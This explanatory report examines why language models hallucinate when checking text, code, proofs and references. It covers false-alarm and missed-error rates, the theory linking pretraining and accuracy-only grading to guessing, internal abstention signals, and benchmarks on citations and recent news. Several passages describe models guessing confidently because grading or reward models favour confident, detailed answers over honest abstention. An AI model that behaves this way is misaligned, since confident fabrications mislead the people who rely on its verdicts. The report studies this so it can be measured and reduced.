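# Why language models hallucinate when they check for errors: missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and unclear instructions

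## What error checking asks of a model and how it can hallucinate

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write, answer questions and follow instructions. It is commonly used for error checking, which means judging whether a text, program, proof or claim contains a mistake, and often locating, explaining or fixing it. Programmers use models to look for security holes in code, and researchers use them to examine papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe peer review by language models as already in use "at production scale".

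A language model hallucinates, in the usual sense of the word, when it fluently and confidently states something false or unsupported, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. When checking for errors, a model may report a bug in correct code or claim that every step of a faulty proof holds. Researchers have proposed many causes of hallucination, including missing or misapplied knowledge, mistakes in a chain of reasoning, and instructions that leave the task unclear or suggest an answer.

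### The parts of a checking task

A checking task has an item, a standard, an instruction and an output. The item is what the model checks, such as a function, a proof, a summary or a sentence from an encyclopedia. The standard is what makes the item right or wrong. It is the state of the world for a factual claim, the source document for a summary, the specification for a program and the rules of inference for a proof.

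A model may have to check the same text against several standards. Skepthical, a paper-reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several language models, compares claims about earlier work with the cited papers, tests equations with computer algebra and recomputes numbers by running code. A paper can pass one of these checks and fail another, for example if its arithmetic is correct but it misreports what its sources found.

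The instruction specifies what the model should examine, what standard it should apply and what it should return. In a study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the instruction was a one-sentence request for a referee report in one condition and 978 lines of operating instructions in another. The one-sentence request doesn't specify what counts as an error or what the model should write if it finds none. Such an instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the verdict depends on.

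The model's output can include a verdict (error or no error), a location, a rationale (the stated reason for the verdict) and a fix. A model can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, it can point to the right line of a program but misdescribe the fault, or describe the fault correctly but propose a repair that breaks something else.

### Three failures

A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested for false alarms by having models check correct database queries. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 called 47% of them defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, and o3-mini none. With 15 cases per model, the differences were not statistically significant.

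A missed error is the opposite failure, in which the model accepts something that contains a mistake. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges of answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, missed errors made up roughly 60–65% of the wrong verdicts from the three best judges. *SLMJury* calls them "false positives" because a positive verdict there means that the answer is correct. Studies of software security use the same phrase for false alarms, because their positive verdict means that the code is vulnerable. This section uses "missed error" and "false alarm" to avoid confusion.

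The model can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model checking a mortgage application against affordability guidelines. The model rightly advises refusal, but it cites a ratio limit of 0.7 where the guidelines set 0.6. Nobody would notice the error from the verdict alone, but using the same limit, the model would wrongly pass a later applicant with a ratio of 0.65.

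This failure is common in at least one field, checking code for vulnerabilities. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested models on vulnerable code and patched versions of it, and 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) rested on incorrect reasoning. The study's strict scoring treats a correct "vulnerable" verdict with the wrong mechanism as a missed error, which seems fair, since a programmer who trusted the report would fix the wrong thing. Measuring this failure takes more work than counting correct verdicts, because someone has to judge the reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), an audit of the same kind of checking, had no existing labels for reasoning errors, so it tested its auditing tool by planting known errors in valid reasoning.

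### Truth, faithfulness and the word "hallucination"

A statement can be true and still be wrong for the task. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. When asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is factually true, but it lacks source faithfulness because the passage does not support it. Suppose a model then checks a summary of the passage that gives the Baker Street address. The summary is correct because it matches the passage, so if the model reports an error on the grounds that Holmes never existed, it raises a false alarm.

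Researchers do not agree on what else "hallucination" should cover. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They argue that confidence should be the dividing line, so that a model which answers "I don't know" has expressed uncertainty and has not hallucinated. (They then sort the confident errors by whether rephrasing the question recovers the right answer.)

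Hallucinations are especially hard to tell from plain mistakes when a model is checking for errors. When a model cites a nonexistent paper in an essay, the invented citation appears in the text. A checker's verdict may be a single word, and "incorrect" looks the same whether the model made up a rule, dropped a minus sign or misread the instruction. A rationale gives the reader more evidence, but a dropped minus sign also shows up there as a confident false statement about the item, so it can still look like a hallucination.

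This report therefore uses "hallucination" to mean a confident statement that is false or lacks support in the material it should rest on, whatever its cause. In error checking, this includes reporting an error that does not exist and declaring faulty work correct. A hedged verdict, such as "this step may be wrong, but I could not confirm it", does not count. This broad definition includes slips that some researchers would call ordinary errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, for instance, reserves the word for inaccuracies in a model's internal picture of the world and separates these from errors that can arise even when the picture is right. The broad definition makes it possible to count failures before knowing what caused them.

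### Precision, recall and rare errors

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker reports. As formulas:

precision = real errors reported ÷ (real errors reported + false alarms)

recall = real errors reported ÷ (real errors reported + missed errors)

A checker can have high recall and still produce mostly false reports. Suppose a model checks 1,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong. If it catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct statements, it reports 18 real errors and 49 false ones.

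| | Reported as errors | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct statements | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 reported errors are real, a precision of 27%, yet the model gave the right verdict on 949 of the 1,000 statements. Correct statements outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real errors found, although the model detects most of the errors. If 500 of the statements were wrong and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the model would report 450 real errors and 25 false alarms, and precision would be 95%.

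When errors are rare, better recall barely raises precision. If the model found all 20 wrong statements, precision would rise only to 29%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.2% of the correct statements would raise precision to about 90%.

For the same reason, precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a system of several cooperating models on vulnerable code and repaired versions of it. The system flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable samples and 86 of 102 repaired ones. Its precision was 48.8%, but about half the samples were vulnerable, so a flag didn't help a programmer tell the two versions apart. If only one sample in fifty were vulnerable, precision at the same rates would be about 2%. This is a hard test because a repaired sample may differ from the original by a single validation call, and ordinary safe code might well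 set off fewer false alarms.

### What a set of flawed items leaves out

To measure invented errors, a benchmark needs correct material that a checker could wrongly flag, and someone has to score the false reports. Many benchmarks lack the material, the scoring or both.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, assembled 713 pairs, each made up of a peer-reviewed machine-learning paper and an error inserted into it. To create the errors, GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages to undermine one of them. Xi and colleagues filtered out errors that the inserting model could find when told that the paper contained one. They then asked five models to list up to ten passages containing errors in each altered paper, the most significant first. A model succeeded if any of its passages matched text affected by the inserted error. GPT 5 did best, succeeding 39.1%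 of the time when all ten passages counted and 9.0% when only the first did. The models would probably have succeeded more often without the filter, which removed the easier errors.

They also measure only recall. GPT 5 typically returned nine passages per paper, and the score does not show how many of them described errors that were not there. Xi and colleagues print one case in full. The inserted error altered a formula for matching reviewers to papers, so that a reviewer's bid added a small constant to the matching score instead of doubling it. Grok 4 returned seven passages, and the sixth contained the altered formula. That counted as a success, and the other six did not lower the model's score. They may have been false alarms, though some may have been real flaws in the original paper that peer review missed.

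The scoring also compares only passages, not reasons, so a model could pick the right formula on invented grounds and still get credit. This matters less for directing human reviewers to suspicious passages, which was the purpose Xi and colleagues had in mind, though reviewers would still spend time on every false lead. It is a serious gap in the evidence about hallucination. Every paper in the set is also flawed, so a model that reported an error in every paper would never be wrong about whether a paper had one.

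*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses a test set that contains only vulnerable functions. Precision is therefore 1.0 "by construction" and accuracy is the same as recall, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%.

Zubeldia and colleagues had reviewing systems examine four copies of each of 30 recent papers, three with inserted errors and one unaltered. A panel of models, helped by computer algebra and executed code, then judged whether the definite complaints about the unaltered copy were correct. They needed the panel because a published paper may contain real mistakes of its own. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers across the leading systems.

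These percentages are not comparable with the 5% in the worked example. Zubeldia and colleagues' "false-positive rate" is the share of complaints that are false, whereas the 5% is the share of correct statements that draw a complaint. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the machine-learning papers with the long instructions instead of the one-sentence request, its false complaints fell from 12 to 9, but its total complaints fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69, so the "rate" rose from 9% to 13%. A reviewer also chooses what to raise, while the systems in the code tests had to judge every sample, which may partly explain why the code results look so much worse.

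### Three causes from the surveys

Surveys of hallucination list many causes and group them in different ways. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) groups them by stage of a model's development and use. It lists missing specialist knowledge, outdated facts and facts too rare for the model to have learned well under training data. It lists ambiguous prompts and weak multi-step reasoning under inference, when the finished model responds to users. The survey's example of an ambiguous prompt is a request to explain recent breakthroughs in energy, which might lead a model to describe "quantum solar cells" and name a scientist who supposedly developed them.

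Pesaranghader and Li include the same three causes under different headings: gaps in the training data, architectures that cannot perform multi-step logic reliably, and prompts that force the model to "fill in the blanks". In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) list ten causes, including underspecified or contradictory prompts and questions that go beyond the training data, but have no separate entry for faulty reasoning. The closest entry is a process in which the model picks a wrong word early and builds on it.

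The surveys also list causes beyond these three, including biased data, randomness in how a model picks its next word, and training that rewards confident-sounding answers. The categories can also overlap, and Pesaranghader and Li say that theirs are not meant to assign a single root cause to each error. These three are useful for studying error checking because each belongs to an identifiable part of the task. The instruction determines which standard applies, and the model has to draw that standard from its stored knowledge whenever the prompt does not supply it. The model then reasons from the item and the standard to a verdict.

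It is unclear whether the causes work the same way in checking, because the surveys draw mostly on studies of models that answer questions or write text. Lamba and colleagues note that hallucination benchmarks frequently focus on question answering, summarization or dialogue. Alansari and Luqman write that hallucination occurs mainly in open-ended generation and less often when a model selects from a few fixed options. The false alarms on repaired code suggest that hallucination is still a risk in checking, even though a verdict of "error" or "no error" is such a selection. A rationale for the verdict is also open-ended text. A model that lacks a fact may invent one when it has to answer a question, but when checking someone else's claim it might raise a false alarm, miss an error or guess right. Only experiments on checking can show which it tends to do.

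## Why missing knowledge turns into a confident verdict

A language model that has never encountered a fact often answers as fluently as one that has. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They prove that the resulting base model will make certain errors even if every document is accurate. Post-training, in which developers tune the base model to follow instructions and answer better, could remove those errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers rely on tests that reward guessing. Their revision for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on guessing.

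### The Is-It-Valid problem

The proof compares writing text with judging it. It divides a set of plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays, into errors (the set E) and valid texts (the set V). "I don't know" counts as valid. A base model generates each text with some probability, so its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E. The training texts contain no errors.

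The Is-It-Valid problem is to label a text as valid or as an error. Half of the test items come from the same distribution as the training texts, so they are valid. The other half are errors drawn at random from E, each equally likely. Any base model can act as a classifier here: it labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. The share of test items that it mislabels is err_iiv. For every base model,

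err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), measures poor calibration. To find it, add up the probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold, add up the probability of the same texts in the training distribution, and take the difference.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. They are equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test. The model generates any error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high.

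The classifier also mislabels valid texts at or below the threshold. Valid texts make up half the test, so the probability of these mislabeled texts in the training distribution is twice their share of the test. The model must generate texts at or below the threshold with that probability, to within δ. There are at most |V| valid texts among them, and the model gives each one a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can account for only a little of the total and the rest must be errors.

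Suppose someone asks a model for a birthday that was missing from its training data, and that people who write about this birthday always state the date. There are 364 wrong dates, so |E| is 364. The right date and "I don't know" are both valid, so |V| is 2. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It mislabels only the right date, but the right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

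A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the model would put all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training distribution, which would make δ equal to 1.

Pretraining makes such a model less likely. Its objective, cross-entropy loss, penalizes a model for giving low probability to real text. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower the loss. A model that has reached a minimum should therefore have a δ near zero. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements showing that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and they note that post-training can make a model less well calibrated.

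### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts, a model will be missing. They use the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. It builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a model may well memorize the facts that appear once, but the number of such facts indicates how many others are absent from the training data.

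If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a singleton rate of s and N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For a well-calibrated model and 100 million examples, this gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. For one million examples it gives only about 8%, so "at least about 20%" is a statement about very large collections. The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that memorizes every fact it sees and guesses the others at random, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

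*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened the model's calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, which halved hallucination in some cases. This fits the theory that a model can hallucinate less than the bound only if it is poorly calibrated. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on the same bound and concludes that simple statistics of the training data can predict a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate.

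Language models are known for inventing references to books and articles, and rarity probably doesn't explain this, because references usually appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They put letter-counting errors in the same class. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the question contained the word. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in a chain of thought, reliably gets such questions right.

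### What carries over to checking

The theorem limits how accurately a base model can write, not how well it can check, although the Is-It-Valid problem looks a lot like error checking. A base model must generate errors if it cannot separate valid texts from errors, but a model may still be a good judge of errors even if it generates them.

The reason the classifier fails does carry over to checking. If a birthday was missing from the training data, a checker that relies on its parametric knowledge (what training has stored in its weights) cannot tell the right date from a wrong one. Its verdict is then unrelated to the truth, unless something else reveals the error, such as a contradiction with another sentence in the document.

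Guessing is wrong half the time in the Is-It-Valid problem because half of the items are errors, but elsewhere the error rate depends on how many statements are wrong and how many the checker flags. Suppose a checker knows nothing about the 1,000 statements in the earlier example, 20 of which are wrong, and flags 30% at random. On average it reports 6 real errors and 294 false alarms, so its precision is 2%, the same as the share of statements that are wrong. An equally ignorant checker that passed every statement would be right 98% of the time.

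The bound also becomes useless when there are only two possible answers. A true-or-false question has one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1, and the minimum error rate for a classifier at chance is zero or less. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, but it concerns patterns that a type of model cannot represent. Their example is a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Those two words don't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so if both are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time.

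Corrections are closer to the case the theorem covers. A checker that flags a wrong birthday and corrects it has to generate a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A checker that doesn't know the birthday might guess correctly that there is an error, then almost certainly give a false date as its reason. Missing knowledge could therefore produce correct verdicts with invented reasons, as well as false alarms and missed errors.

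Even so, the theorem applies to base models, which people rarely use as checkers. A tuned model need not be calibrated in the sense of δ. A checker may also be able to look the fact up in a document in its prompt, or be allowed to answer "cannot tell". Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that a system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Their framework also leaves out ambiguous requests, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines, so it does not apply to errors that come from unclear instructions.

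Permission to abstain helps some models much more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. The models still classified the invented species in 33.6% of 11,399 responses. The rate was 0.5% for gpt-5-nano and 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct.

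### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for much of the guessing that remains after post-training. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where such a reply might still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

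Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues first gave the models the plain questions, then added a statement that only right answers earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
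| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The second run shows that GPT-5-mini had left questions unanswered that it could have guessed at. When asked to guess, it slightly exceeded o4-mini's accuracy.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with confidence c can expect an answer to earn

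c − (1 − c) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero when c(1−t) is greater than (1−c)t. The term ct appears on both sides with a minus sign, so the condition reduces to c > t. Answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to 3 points and 0.9 to 9 points. (The 2025 version gives 2 points for 0.75, which is a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating the penalty changes which methods look good. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 36% in the case of Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question stated the scoring, the method improved the score of every model at every penalty,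 including zero. (At zero penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

The experiment shows that measuring accuracy can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers chasing accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The evidence that rewards during training matter is more direct. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models received a reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the incentive argument to reward models, which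 score a model's answers during post-training. If they give higher scores to long and confident answers than to accurate ones, training will push the model toward detailed fabrications.

### A checker with only two answers

Many checking tasks allow only "error" or "no error", so the checker can't abstain. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, its best policy is to report an error whenever it estimates the probability of one at above 50%. The output is the same whether that estimate is 51% or 99%, so a reader can't tell how confident the checker was.

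A checker's decision threshold is how strongly it must suspect an error before reporting it, and the best threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed error. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of a, a missed error has a loss of b, and the probability of an error is q. Reporting has an expected loss of (1−q)a and passing has an expected loss of qb, so reporting is better when q > a/(a+b). If missing a security hole is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the checker should report any suspected hole with a probability above 10%. Many of its reports will then be false, which is reasonable as long as it presents them as suspicions.

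When a checker lacks the relevant fact, the item provides no evidence, so q stays at the checker's prior estimate of the share of items with errors. The checker will pass every such item if that estimate is low and flag every one if it is above half. The same gap in knowledge can therefore cause missed errors in one setting and false alarms in another.

Adding "cannot tell" as a third answer helps only if wrong verdicts are penalized heavily enough. The likelier of the two verdicts always has a probability of at least 1/2. Since answering is worthwhile when confidence exceeds t, abstaining is never worthwhile at a penalty below 1 point, and at exactly 1 point it is at best a tie. At a penalty of 3 points, the checker should say "error" when the probability of an error, q, is above 75%, "no error" when it is below 25%, and "cannot tell" in between.

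All of this assumes that the checker's confidence is accurate. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models abstained more than before. But without the two-answer method, their scores were still negative, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Internal signals of knowing an entity

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something inside it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that respond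 to only one group.

Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers of the network.

Ferrando and colleagues also changed the strength of the features to test whether they affect the model's behavior. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom the model declined to discuss without the change. The effects were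 similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The researchers found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training made use of an existing signal.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another and found a related mechanism. By default, the model tends to respond that it doesn't know, but features for known entities suppress this default and let an answer through. In their account, a name such as Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch the default off even when the model lacks the fact in question, so it answers anyway. The researchers caution that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the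 examples they published are ones where it worked.

A model can also be familiar with an entity and still have a wrong fact stored about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up in other languages, found that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Changing the strength of the entity features still affected its answers, although the stored fact was wrong.

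Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied what happens when a model answers despite having a warning signal. They gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, including some about passages that did not contain the answer. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It also helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In a random pair with one of each, it favored answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

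In all ten models, a small group of components drove the decision to answer or abstain. Those that push toward answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that push toward abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Moderately strengthening the late components cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read the components separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful information that they were not using, which is why Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of control, not of knowledge. Their result covers questions with no available answer, and they did not study wrong answers to questions that a model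 could have answered.

In all these experiments, models answered or completed factual prompts, and none were asked to check someone else's claim. A checker probably has similar signals when it reads an unfamiliar name. But if it can only output "error" or "no error", those signals can't trigger a refusal. They might go unused, or the checker might treat the unfamiliar name itself as a sign of an error and raise a false alarm.

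## Missing and misapplied knowledge in checking experiments

Many language models treat unfamiliarity as a sign of an error when they check references to recent papers, and most tend to do the same when they judge claims about recent news. Models can also make mistakes because of what they know. If a summary adds a true fact that its source does not contain, they often fail to flag it.

### References the model does not remember

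*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models can tell real references from fabricated ones without looking anything up. The real references came from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Most of the fabricated ones were real references that had been altered, for example by swapping in another paper's authors, and a language model invented others. Each tested model labelled every reference valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The researchers ran the test on papers from 2021–2023 and again on papers from 2024–2025, many of which came out after the models' training cutoffs (the dates their training data end).

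| | Real references flagged, 2021–23 | Real references flagged, 2024–25 | Fabrications caught, 2021–23 | Fabrications caught, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7% | 7% | 75% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 25% | 48% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 60% | 50% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 76% | 61% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 76% | 84% | 96% |

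The last four models caught more of the recent fabrications than of the older ones, but only because they flagged more references overall. GPT-5.1 flagged 96% of the recent fabrications and 76% of the real recent papers, so a flag from it was weak evidence that a reference was fabricated. Eight of the 12 models in the study flagged about 60% or more of the real recent references.

The false alarms depend partly on when a model's training data end. GPT-5.1, whose data end in September 2024, flagged 56% of the real papers from 2024 or earlier in the recent set and 99% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose data end in August 2025, flagged 28% and 57% of the same papers, respectively. The two models may differ in other ways, so the later cutoff may not explain the whole drop. GPT-5.4 also still flagged more than a quarter of the papers published before its cutoff, and a model can fail to recall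 a paper that was in its training data.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested what the models remembered by giving them the titles and years of 150 real recent papers and asking for the authors and venue. GPT-5.1 could not name any paper's authors, and as a checker it flagged 92% of the papers. Claude Opus 4.7 named the authors for 29% of the papers. It accepted 91% of the papers it remembered and nearly as many of the others, 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between, accepting half of the papers it did not remember and answering "uncertain" to about a quarter.

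The same gap in knowledge therefore produced false alarms in one model and acceptance in another, as one would expect if the two had different prior estimates of how common errors are. (Some of Opus 4.7's acceptances may still reflect memory, since a model might recognize a paper without being able to name its authors.)

A checker that accepts unfamiliar references can still catch many fabrications. Opus 4.7 caught 72% of the recent ones, probably because many have faults that a checker can see without knowing the paper, such as a nonexistent conference or a future date. Nearly every model did worst on swapped author lists and on titles that differ from the real one by a word or two, which a checker can detect only by knowing the exact bibliographic details.

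The comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7's rate on the older references rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, with the same prompt and model name.

A model that doesn't know a paper should answer "uncertain", which the prompt allowed, but GPT-5.1 gave that answer for only 2% of the recent references. When the prompt also included a reminder that training data have a cutoff and an instruction not to guess, GPT-5.1 answered "uncertain" to 94% of the recent references and raised no false alarms on the rest. However, it also answered "uncertain" to 53% of the older references, which it had previously judged. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reacted, and its false alarms fell only from 60% to 47%. Only Sonnet 4.6 abstained selectively, on 49% of the recent references and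 9% of the older ones. False alarms therefore depend not only on missing knowledge but also on how the model responds to it, which the prompt can change.

### Looking the reference up

Database searches, which should fill the gap, made false alarms more common in the same study. With up to five searches per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the fabrications from 2021–2023, up from 84%, but its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose from 13% to 43% when it used a search tool that Kim, Brendel and Reizinger wrote. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although no single database covers every paper. New papers also take weeks or months to reach some databases, so searches may help least with these papers, which models are also least likely to remember.

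A model that searches can repeat the mistake it makes from memory, treating a missing record as evidence of fabrication. *LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a model to check encyclopedia articles written by other models, guards against this with an explicit rule. The checker may call a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts it, and must answer "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't address it. According to *LLMpedia*, a checker without this rule confuses the two cases and labels too many claims as false.

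Results also improved when the search tool ran first and Sonnet 4.6 received only the references the tool couldn't resolve. Together they caught 99% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 4% of the real references. That is probably a best case, because the researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark.

Machine-learning conferences already screen submissions in this way. ICLR 2026 rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and reported a significant rate of false alarms from its automated checker. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), both ICLR and NeurIPS pass flagged references to human reviewers. The reviewers are needed because, if 2% of references are fabricated, only about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct, even though it had the fewest false alarms of any model on the older papers.

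### Events after the cutoff

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and the reply began "That didn't happen." CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the system's failure to search as well as its training cutoff. Even without a search, the system could have replied that it had no information about January 2026 instead of denying the event.

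*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a larger scale. It collects claims that professional fact-checkers have examined, many with images or videos. The newest set has 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. Half are true and fairly presented, and half are false or misleading. A model rates each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound), with 0 for "not enough information". Its error is the average squared distance from the correct rating. Rating a claim +1 when the correct rating is −1, or the reverse, gives a squared error of 4, while answering 0 never gives more than 1.

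| | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
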